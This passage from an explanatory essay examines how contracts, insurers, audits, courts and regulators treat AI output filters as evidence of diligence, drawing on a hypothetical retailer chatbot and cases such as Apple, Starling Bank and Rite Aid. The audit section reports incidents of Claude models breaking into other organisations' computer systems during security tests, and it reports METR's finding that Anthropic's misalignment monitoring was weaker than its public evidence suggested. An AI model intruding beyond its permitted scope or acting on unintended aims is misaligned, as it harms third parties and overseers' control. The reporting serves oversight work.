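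### Rival indemnities

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain a stricter exclusion. Customers lose the indemnity if they or their users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. A company could lose the indemnity because it never switched on an optional tool or because one of its users ignored a warning. The word "relevant" presumably limits the exclusion. For example, OpenAI's moderation service has no category for copyright, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the service was relevant to the publisher's claim.

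Google's clause, which Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reprints, excludes from the indemnity a customer that "disregards, disables, or circumvents" source citations, filters, instructions or other tools that Google supplies. When it announced the indemnity in 2023, Google Cloud described the condition more loosely, as following responsible AI practices. A customer who had read only the announcement might not have realised that disregarding a single citation could forfeit the indemnity.

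Microsoft's list offers the same choice for GitHub's coding assistant as for other code, which is to block suggestions that match public code or to annotate them and comply with the licences. GitHub has used its own generative AI terms since 5 March 2026, and Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) describes them as similar to Microsoft's.

Amazon excludes cover if the customer's own inputs infringed someone's rights, according to the part of its clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Its cloud business, AWS (2025), separately forbids customers to circumvent safety filters intentionally. That rule governs use of the service, so AWS can object to a violation even if nobody sues over copyright.

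The companies also differ on editing. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply to output that has been modified or combined with products from elsewhere, and Google's covers only unmodified output. Microsoft excludes modified output only if the customer knew or should have known that the modification was likely to infringe. Under OpenAI's wording, a retailer could lose its copyright cover if an editor corrected a dangerous sentence in a cleaning guide, which would discourage safety edits.

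Switching models can have the same effect. Customers of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, can connect a model from another company. SAMexpert reports that they then lose the commitment for that model's output, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required filters.

### What the indemnity leaves out

An indemnity settles which of the two companies that signed it pays. The publisher didn't sign it, so it can still sue the retailer, and the court will decide the case under copyright law. Whether Microsoft pays the damages or refuses doesn't show whether the retailer was careful.

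The promise also covers only some intellectual property claims. If the model put a rival's logo on a picture in the retailer's newsletter, Microsoft could decline to defend a trademark claim. A picture of a famous cartoon character might lead to both a copyright claim, which Microsoft would cover, and a trademark claim, which it would not. The promise does not cover defamation, discrimination, invasion of privacy or physical injury.

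The customer who mixed bleach with limescale remover therefore gets nothing from Microsoft's indemnity, directly or indirectly. Microsoft asks for tests that detect copied material, so the retailer could have met every condition, including the test report, without anyone having a reason to ask about chlorine gas during testing.

For injuries, the contract can instead require the customer to indemnify the provider. Microsoft warns that its online services are not designed for "High-Risk Use", meaning any use in which an error or other failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Customers who use them that way do so at their own risk. They must cover Microsoft's costs and damages from resulting claims, including claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently, and the contract's usual limits on liability don't apply.

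If the poisoned customer sued both companies, Microsoft might argue that answering questions about hazardous chemicals is a high-risk use of a chatbot, so the retailer should pay Microsoft's legal costs. The retailer would reply that it had rented the software to handle orders and returns. The definition of high-risk use is broad enough to make Microsoft's argument plausible, though some legal systems restrict clauses that make one party pay for another's negligence. Either way, the customer could still claim against both.

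The clause may also help the injured person's lawyers. Microsoft tells its customers to design every application so that a failure doesn't reduce people's safety below a reasonable level. The injured person generally can't enforce a contract between two companies, but could cite it as evidence that Microsoft had warned the retailer.

### Usage terms and app store rules

Vendors attach other duties to the use of their models, and using a default filter doesn't fulfill them. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires customers to put strong controls on inputs and outputs, test their applications continuously under appropriate human oversight, give users a way to report problems, and respond reasonably to those reports. The retailer that ignored a complaint about the bleach advice in March would have broken the last of these rules, regardless of how well its filter worked.

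The content bans in Microsoft's code apply regardless of the filter settings. The ban on hate speech has no exception for the low-severity text that the default filter passes. A customer can therefore keep the default filter, publish text that it passes, and still breach the code. Microsoft may run its own classifiers to look for breaches and can limit a customer's access to the service.

AWS imposes its main duties on customers who use AI for consequential decisions, including those that affect someone's health or safety. These customers must assess the risks and add suitable human oversight, testing and safeguards. AWS can ask them about their compliance, and it makes them and their users responsible for all advice given. OpenAI's terms for its agent features similarly make users responsible for setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. If the retailer used such an agent for refunds,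 it couldn't blame the vendor's filter for a refund that nobody had checked.

Paying the vendor to set up the system doesn't change much. Microsoft now supplies all its consultants' deliverables "as is" unless a separate agreement provides otherwise, and SAMexpert notes that this covers work the customer has paid for. The customer has to test that work, and AWS likewise makes its consulting clients solely responsible for testing and deploying the AI systems it recommends. If the vendor's own engineers configured a retailer's filter badly, the retailer could still complain that they had worked unprofessionally, but under Microsoft's standard terms the remedy is redoing the work or a refund.

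App stores also treat filters as one duty among several. Apple requires apps that carry users' posts to have a method of filtering objectionable material, a way to report it, timely responses to reports, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let people report offensive output from within the app. If the retailer put customer reviews in its app and had only a filter, Apple could reject the app however accurate the filter was. The additional rules make up for some of the filter's misses, since users can report abusive reviews that get through. They would have done little for the customer with the bleach, who had no reason to report an answer that looked helpful.

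### How insurers treat AI safeguards

The retailer's own insurer may not pay for an injury that Microsoft doesn't cover. A general liability policy normally pays when a customer gets hurt, but some insurers now exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that they could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a still wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals.

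Exclusions like these don't depend on how careful the policyholder was. If the retailer's policy contained Verisk's broadest form, the insurer could refuse the poisoning claim whether the retailer had the best filter on the market or none. That removes one of the usual rewards for taking precautions. Insurers have reason to be cautious, however, because thousands of businesses may rent the same model and filter. One blind spot could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas a fire in one shop rarely damages others.

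Other insurers sell cover designed for AI and look at the safeguards first. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay if the system later performs much worse, for instance if a chatbot's rate of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. This condition concerns the system's results, but only whether they have worsened since the assessment. The retailer's chatbot would probably have given the same bleach advice on the day it was assessed, so the accident might not count as a decline.

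The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched in the same year, combines insurance with certification. A business has its AI agents audited against the company's standard, AIUC-1, and insurers use the result to help decide whether to cover the agents and at what price. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to ask whether the safeguards work, provided the audit tests the risks the policy covers.

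A policyholder also has to describe its safeguards accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the authentication protected only the firewall and not the server the attackers had entered. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy, leaving the manufacturer without cover. A retailer that told an insurer "we filter all AI output" could face a similar dispute if its filter only annotated output, or was never applied to the refund requests.

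### What the conditions reward

Smith and Nowbar defended Microsoft's filter requirement as a way of "creating incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns". The requirement probably does create such incentives, since switching on two filters takes minutes, a record of the settings is easy to keep, and customers know in advance what they have to do.

But the customer qualifies for the protection by choosing a setting. Suppose the filter misses 5% of copied passages for one retailer and 50% for another, which publishes in a language the filter handles badly. Both qualify on the same terms, unless the second retailer finds significant copying in its own tests and does nothing. Microsoft lets the customer design those tests and sets no maximum rate of copying, so a retailer that tests very little is unlikely to find much. Conversely, the annotate rule denies cover even to a business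 whose editors catch more copying than the automatic block would.

Microsoft has a stronger incentive than its customers to make its filter more accurate, because it pays when the filter misses a copied passage in a covered product. It is also the party best able to improve the filter. The contract assigns the cost of physical injuries to the customer, even though the customer can't retrain the model or the filter. The retailer can still write its own rule about bleach, but the copyright commitment gives it no reason to.

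## Audits of filters and the evidence on box-ticking

Microsoft's copyright promise depends on how a customer set its filter, which anyone can check from a dated record of the settings. An auditor can also check whether the filter works. An audit report's value as evidence of due diligence depends on which of these the auditor checked.

### What an auditor can check

Suppose the retailer hires an auditor. The table runs from the weakest claim the auditor could confirm to the strongest.

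| Claim | Evidence the auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer has a filter | Contract, invoice or code | Nobody switched it on |
| The filter was on | Dated settings, logs and a live test | It misses most harmful answers |
| It meets its stated error rate | A repeat of the vendor's test | The test doesn't resemble the retailer's traffic |
| The rate holds on the retailer's own traffic | People's judgments of real passes and flags | The few misses are the dangerous ones |
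| Harm fell | Injuries and complaints, with a fair comparison | Something else caused the fall |

An auditor can check that the filter is on by sending a harmful test message through the live chatbot, but this shows only what the filter does today. To establish what it did on the evening of the accident, the auditor needs dated settings and a log without gaps. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic then raised its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". During those months, the company could presumably have told an auditor in good faith that the classifier was in place.

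Repeating the vendor's test with the retailer's version and threshold takes more work, and a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If the auditor tries 200 harmful examples and the filter misses 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 15%.

The retailer's own traffic is even harder to audit. A sample of flagged answers shows roughly how many flags are false alarms, but misses are so rare among passed answers that even a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reporting "no misses found" would then be accurate but misleading. Auditors would do better to concentrate on answers that mention hazardous products, where a miss is more likely and more serious.

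The sample also has to come from all the relevant traffic. In July 2026 Anthropic described three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

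The other 472 million transcripts got only the first scan, so the result depends on how well that scan worked. Still, Anthropic found the fourth incident because an outsider was going to look at the records, so an audit can be useful even before the auditor has read anything.

Showing that harm fell is the hardest. Suppose a better filter reduces the retailer's misses from 100 to 60 a month. If 1 in 100 misses causes an injury, the expected number of injuries falls from 12 a year to about 7. But even with the old filter, there is a 9% chance of seven or fewer injuries in a year, so the retailer might need several years of data to show that the new filter had helped. By then it would probably have replaced the chatbot. A good estimate of the miss rate on its own traffic is usually the strongest evidence a small company can realistically get.

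### Error rates and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires published error rates and audits from some online services. Under Article 15, online services other than small businesses must report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

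Article 15 doesn't define the error rate. One convenient measure is the share of automated removals that the platform later reverses. Suppose a platform's filter removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 2% of all automated removals or 40% of appealed removals.

Neither figure is the filter's actual false alarm rate. Many people whose posts are removed never appeal, and some appeals fail when they should succeed. To estimate how many removals were wrong, the platform would have to check a random sample of them. Neither that sample nor the appeals would show how many harmful posts the filter passed, because both cover only removed posts.

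A platform can also lower the 2% error rate without improving its filter. If it starts counting 9,000,000 removals of obvious spam, and nobody appeals against those, the rate drops to 0.2% even though the number of mistakes is still 20,000. An average across languages can similarly hide a high error rate in one of them. If 10,000 of the original 1,000,000 removals were of posts in Maltese, and the platform reversed a fifth of those and 1.8% of the rest, its overall rate would still be about 2%. The breakdown by language should show this, provided the platform has enough Maltese cases to calculate a meaningful rate.

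Article 37 requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion on the platform's compliance is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In either of the last two cases, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

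An auditor can check the Article 15 figures by confirming that the platform did reverse 2% of its removals. This would show that the calculation is right, but not that the filter works well. The audit also covers the platform's duty to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the serious risks it has identified. To judge whether a filter is an effective measure, an auditor has to look at the harm that remains. A positive opinion on the whole Act may therefore rest on strong evidence for one duty and weak evidence for another, and anyone who cites it in court should say which part concerned the filter.

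### Low risk for another reason

An auditor can also agree that a system is safe without rating its safeguards highly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument is partly that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and partly that safeguards, including monitoring and classifiers that block certain actions, would probably prevent much of the harm.

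Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

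In a fair heading for the review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk is low. A company that wanted to prove its diligence could quote only the finding of low risk. But if the risk is low because the models can't do much damage, the finding no longer applies when a more capable model arrives, even if the safeguards stay the same. Similarly, an auditor might rate the retailer's chatbot as low-risk because it answers only questions about opening hours and returns. That rating would no longer apply once the retailer let the chatbot give advice about cleaning products.

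Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR has since had much more access. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that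 Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

These reviews were worth having because METR publicly disagreed with the company on important points. But a court that received such a report as evidence of due diligence would have to trust METR about the redacted parts unless it ordered Anthropic to produce them. Without those parts, the other side's expert couldn't challenge any tests they describe.

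### New audit duties and management certificates

Illinois has the first state law requiring large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They made this voluntary commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

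These duties apply to a few very large developers. The retailer might receive an audit report from its vendor, but a report on catastrophic risk won't show whether the retailer's chatbot gives safe advice about bleach.

Smaller companies are more likely to come across ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must show, among other things, that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, monitors its systems, audits itself and corrects problems. The certifier checks whether the company has this process and follows it, but doesn't have to test the filter with harmful messages, and the standard sets no maximum miss rate. A certified retailer has better evidence that it assesses risks systematically, but its list of risks could still omit chlorine gas.

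### When courts accept the form

A court could give any of these documents more credit than it deserves. Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible forms of compliance without achieving the rule's intended effect. The best evidence that courts reward it comes from American employment cases. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999.

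The researchers took every fiftieth opinion from a legal database, replacing those that didn't decide a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how each judge treated 45 kinds of formal structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. They counted a judge as deferring if he or she took a structure as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated, either without examining whether it was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

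In one such case, *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman said her immediate supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy required her to complain to him first and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with the reporting rule but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common over time. In trial courts, it occurred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. According to Edelman and colleagues, deference was most likely when the employees had little clout and when the judge had to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions.

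Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study case outcomes. Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of cases. With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to reduced the odds of such a victory by about two thirds, which would lower a 43% chance to about 20%. A structure that the judge had examined and found adequate reduced the odds only slightly more. Judges deferred to almost twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

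This doesn't prove that deference caused the losses. A judge might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the grievance procedure to make the opinion more convincing. Krieger and colleagues tested for this, and the effect remained when they controlled for judges' politics and when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was also about as large in a subset of cases where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee, so judges who deferred there were probably not doing so on purpose. The researchers suspect a mental shortcut, in which a company with proper procedures seems like one that behaves properly.

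Judges could easily take the same shortcut with a filter, because it looks technical and responsible and most of them can't tell a good classifier from a bad one. The plaintiff usually has little power and no access to the logs. In *Walters*, nobody contested the praise from OpenAI's own expert, so the judge had no competing evidence to weigh.

However, an expert can run 1,000 test cases through a filter, which is impossible with an employer's intentions. A judge can therefore find out whether the filter works, as the Guangzhou court did when it found that other prompts still produced images of Ultraman. The employment data also end in 1999 and come from a single area of American law, so the two-thirds figure can't be used to estimate how much a filter would shift the odds in a chatbot case. The research still gives claimants a good reason to produce evidence about whether a filter is adequate,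 because some judges won't ask for it.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to go beyond formal policies by requiring employers to measure bias. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

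The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with the law by publishing the 0.6, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some documents may have been too well hidden to find, and some employers may have had no tool that the law covers. Because the law largely leaves employers to decide whether their tools are covered, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

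Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They reported that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

Enforcement didn't make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

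New York's experience is directly relevant to filters where a company decides for itself whether a duty applies. For example, a file-sharing site can avoid Ofcom's hash matching measure by rating its own risk as low, until Ofcom disputes the rating. New York's experience is less relevant to rules with a fixed scope, such as the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users. Because so few employers published audits, we can also learn little from New York about whether carrying out a bias audit makes a hiring tool fairer.

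### The case for simple conditions

Checkable conditions are still useful. The retailer can confirm in ten minutes that its filter blocks harmful text, keeps a log and covers refund requests. A proper test would require its staff to read 30,000 cleared answers, which would take 250 hours at 30 seconds each. If the law accepted only such a test as evidence, many small shops would either give up chatbots or ignore the law. Requiring a short list of settings instead would get basic protection to far more customers.

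Simple conditions also produce records that courts can use. When a contract or code requires a dated record of the filter's settings, a judge can find out what the filter was doing on a given evening without hearing competing expert testimony. A shop that skipped a free and obvious step will have trouble explaining why. Vendors also benefit because they can make the required settings the default for thousands of customers at once.

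Some filter conditions also protect people more directly than a grievance procedure does. Hash matching against a good database removes known images whether or not anyone at the company cares about the rule, whereas an anti-harassment policy has no effect until someone follows it. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about the protection against that kind of harm by checking that the tool is on.

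Even the research on symbolic compliance supports some formal conditions. Krieger and colleagues cite Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who found that hiring and promotion goals with deadlines increased the number of women and minorities in management when employers were accountable for meeting them, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. Formal conditions seem to work better when they specify a result and someone checks it.

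The case for simple conditions is therefore strong where the risk is common and the tool is known to reduce it, but weak where the danger comes from the company's own business, as with a shop that sells both bleach and limescale remover. Such a shop might spend ten minutes on the settings and conclude that it was finished. A legislator could make this less likely by treating the list as a minimum and also requiring the company to write down what could go wrong in its business that the filter doesn't cover. The answer would be harder to audit, but an auditor could at least check whether the company had written one. A contract could include the same requirement.

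### Automated compliance checkers

A small company might rely entirely on software to work out what the EU's AI Act requires of it. Online tools now offer to do this, usually through a questionnaire, and one had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined twelve of these tools. They also described six imaginary AI systems, including a customer service chatbot at an online shop, to eight of the tools and analysed the resulting 48 reports.

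The tools were better at sorting systems into categories than at explaining what to do next. Ten of the twelve covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems. Only four, none of them questionnaires, covered the requirement for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where a filter's performance would matter most. Tao and colleagues think this is because a few questions can't settle such matters, which require evidence about data, logs and testing.

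The average report length ranged from 46 words for one tool to more than 1,000 for another. On average, 65% of the sentences contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Some of this hedging is fair, since the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have. But the reports often left out which fact was missing or how it would change the answer. For the shop's chatbot, one tool's report listed certain transparency obligations the user had to follow but included no steps for doing so.

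None of the twelve tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or made sense. One chatbot-based tool first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer may have been right, but an objection might also change a correct answer. Two tools gave compliance scores whose basis wasn't always clear, so a company could quote a score that reflected only its own answers.

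Tao and colleagues measured what the tools covered and how they expressed it, not whether every answer was legally correct. They recommend using the tools for initial orientation, not as evidence of compliance, and warn of a "false sense of compliance". That seems right. If the retailer produced such a report in court, the customer in hospital would point out that nobody had asked about the products, only about the AI Act.

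### Certificates as proof of diligence

A much more ambitious proposal would make the evidence itself checkable by software. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, wants every AI system in a high-risk use to carry a digital certificate, much as an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness. Each certificate would cover one system in one place for one purpose, and regulators, insurers and customers could look it up. Saparning describes it as "non-repudiable proof of due diligence and compliance".

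The system would get five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. By default, each score would have to reach a threshold set for the country and type of use. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach it. This is better than averaging the scores, because excellent records could not make up for a missing off switch.

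However, Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, and the third-party score as the size of the effects on others. Under a rule that requires high scores, the most dangerous systems would pass both tests. The rule works only if both scales are reversed, so that 100 means the least harm. That is presumably the intention and would be easy to fix, but a rule that software enforces automatically needs an explicit scale.

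A bundle of evidence supports the scores and might include test results, monitoring plans and legal declarations. The software would take a cryptographic hash of each document so that anyone could detect a later change. The signed certificate would contain a hash of the whole file. If a serious incident occurred or the system changed, the authority could revoke the certificate, and everyone who relied on it would see the revocation.

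This would solve some practical problems. The retailer could prove which filter version and settings it had declared on a given date, and that it hadn't rewritten its test report after the accident. A vendor couldn't deny having supplied a document it had signed. A certificate that can be revoked is also better than an annual one that stays in force after a disaster, provided somebody reports the incident.

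But a hash shows only that a document hasn't changed, not that it was true, that the tests were any good, or that the live system matched the description. Before scoring, the software would check that every required type of evidence was present, intact and consistent. Saparning argues that this prevents compliance that exists only on paper. The check would catch a missing report, but it could accept a monitoring plan that nobody follows. The thresholds might stop a weak system if the tests behind the scores covered the right dangers.

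Suppose the retailer gets such a certificate using the vendor's test results, which cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Every document in the evidence file is genuine, the file cannot have been altered, and every score is above the threshold. After the customer is poisoned, the retailer presents the certificate as proof of its diligence. The customer's lawyers find that none of the tests in the file covered mixing cleaning products.

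## What regulators have demanded beyond a working filter

Financial regulators dealt with mistaken clearances long before chatbots existed. Banks and international companies use software to check their customers' names against a sanctions list of people and organisations they may not do business with. A pass means only that the software found no match. When a listed name gets through, regulators ask how the company set up the software, whether anyone had tested it, and what the company did once it discovered the mistake.

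### The name that Apple's software missed

In February 2015 OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, listed a Slovenian software company called SIS as a significant narcotics trafficker. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store. Apple checked the newly listed names against its app developers the same day, as its procedures required, but the check did not flag SIS.

According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), the company appeared as "SIS DOO" in Apple's records and as "SIS d.o.o." on OFAC's list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd", and Apple's tool didn't match the two versions. Other information in Apple's records could have exposed the error. They contained the address that OFAC had published for SIS, and they named the company's majority owner, whom OFAC had also listed, as the account administrator. But Apple screened only people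 recorded as "developers", so the software never checked him.

In April 2015 Apple helped transfer some of the apps to a company incorporated days after the listing. That September SIS transferred the rest to another company, whose owner replaced the bank details on the account with his own. No Apple employee looked at these changes, and the software didn't screen the account again. Apple made 47 payments for the blocked apps before the violations ended in May 2017.

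Apple discovered the problem in February 2017, after improving its screening tool, and reported itself to OFAC. The maximum penalty was $74,331,860. Because Apple had come forward and OFAC considered the case "non-egregious", OFAC started its calculation at $576,434, half the value of the transactions (Apple had collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded the apps). OFAC then weighed the other circumstances and settled for $466,912, 19% less.

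OFAC gave Apple credit for its clean record, its prompt answers and the small share of its business involved. The aggravating factors were Apple's size and experience, the "multiple points of failure" in its compliance programme, and its payments to one of the companies, which continued for months after Apple had identified SIS.

Apple reconfigured the tool to handle differences in spelling, capital letters and national company suffixes, and introduced a yearly review of how it worked. The company also began screening the people and banks that received payments, rewrote the instructions for employees who review possible matches, and trained all its staff.

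### Why care lowers the penalty but doesn't excuse the breach

Civil liability under US sanctions is strict, so a company can break the rules without being careless. Apple could not defend itself by showing that its software had cleared SIS. The law imposes this duty of result because a payment to a drug trafficker does the same damage however carefully the sender checked the name.

When OFAC sets a penalty, it considers how much care the company took. Its 2019 framework for compliance programmes recommends management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and training, and OFAC can reduce the penalty if a company had an effective programme. The framework also lists faulty screening filters as a common cause of violations, such as software that misses an alternative spelling. Weaknesses in a programme can count against a company, as they did in Apple's case.

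Adjustable penalties also give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes. If OFAC had considered Apple's case egregious and Apple had not reported it, the calculation would have started at the $74.3 million maximum. Assuming that hiding a known violation would have led to that result, silence would have carried a lower expected penalty only if the chance of discovery was below about 0.8% ($576,434 divided by $74,331,860).

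In the bleach case, by contrast, records of testing could help the retailer avoid liability altogether.

### Starling Bank's 39 names

In January 2023 Starling, a British app-based bank, discovered that its software had been comparing individual customers only with sanctioned people who had UK citizenship or residency. Those were 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, or about 1.3%. The fault had existed since July 2017, and throughout that time Starling could truthfully have said that it screened its customers automatically.

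The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK regulator that fined Starling, describes several ways the bank could have found the fault earlier. The system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers between July 2022 and the end of January 2023. Starling had no formal method for testing the software, no record of any test, and no regular data on how many alerts it generated. After Starling corrected the setting and rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, it got about 48,000 alerts in two weeks. Most were presumably false matches, but somebody watching the monthly totals would have noticed that there should have been some alerts.

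The FCA had also warned Starling in March 2021 that the bank was checking customers only against sanctioned people known to live in the UK or have UK links, contrary to its own policy. At least one sanctioned person later opened an account.

Starling had other problems besides the wrong setting. It screened customers only once every 14 days, and only after it had opened their accounts. It checked payments with a tool designed for customers' names, and did not check some international payments at all. It had also rated its sanctions risk as low without considering factors such as payments from cryptocurrency platforms.

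The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for its screening failure and for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after it had agreed not to. The FCA's formula gave 15% of the bank's revenue for the period, or about £168 million, which the FCA considered disproportionate and reduced to £40 million. A 30% discount for settling brought this down to £28 million, and the FCA added £959,426 for the money Starling had earned from the breach, with interest.

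Although another body enforces the UK's sanctions, the FCA could penalise Starling for poor screening because its rules require a bank to take reasonable care over its systems. It did not have to prove that a particular payment was illegal. Starling began screening customers daily, bought a new tool to screen payments, scheduled regular tests and started tracking alerts. Outside testers found the customer screening effective in November 2023 and the payment screening effective in March 2024.

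In a much larger Australian case, the Federal Court ordered Westpac in 2020 to pay A$1.3 billion for breaking anti-money laundering law, mostly by failing to report more than 19.5 million international transfers on time. AUSTRAC, the agency that brought the case, also alleged that Westpac had known since 2013 that frequent small payments to the Philippines and South-East Asia could indicate child exploitation. The bank introduced suitable automated checks for one payment channel in 2018 but not for the others. A payment on another channel could therefore clear the bank's monitoring because the software was not set up to detect the pattern, much as the retailer's filter passed the bleach advice.

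### Rite Aid's false matches

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them.

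The FTC applied the rule on unfairness to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The software compared shoppers with pictures of people whom staff suspected of theft or other misconduct, and alerted employees to matches. In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged thousands of false matches. One picture allegedly produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the country, so the alerts could not all have been for the same person. In another incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

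Even a low error rate could have produced results like these. If a store scans 1,000 shoppers a day and wrongly matches one, while a person who is on the list comes in once a month, staff would get about 30 false alerts for every correct one. According to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't test the software's accuracy before using it or track false matches afterwards, and it fed the system poor-quality pictures. The vendor had disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract, so Rite Aid had little basis for assuming that someone else had checked.

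Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to an order that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. The order also set conditions for any similar biometric system the company might use:

- It must assess the risks in writing, including the risk that errors fall more heavily on people of a particular race or sex.
- It must test accuracy before launch and at least once a year, under conditions close to those of actual use.
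- It must train the employees who act on the system's results.
- It must tell people when it acts against them because of an alert, and investigate their complaints.
- It must stop using the system if it can't control the risks.

Most of these conditions could apply to a chatbot's filter with hardly any change. A filter that wrongly refuses or bans customers can also treat some groups worse than others.

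### Claims about AI that checks other things

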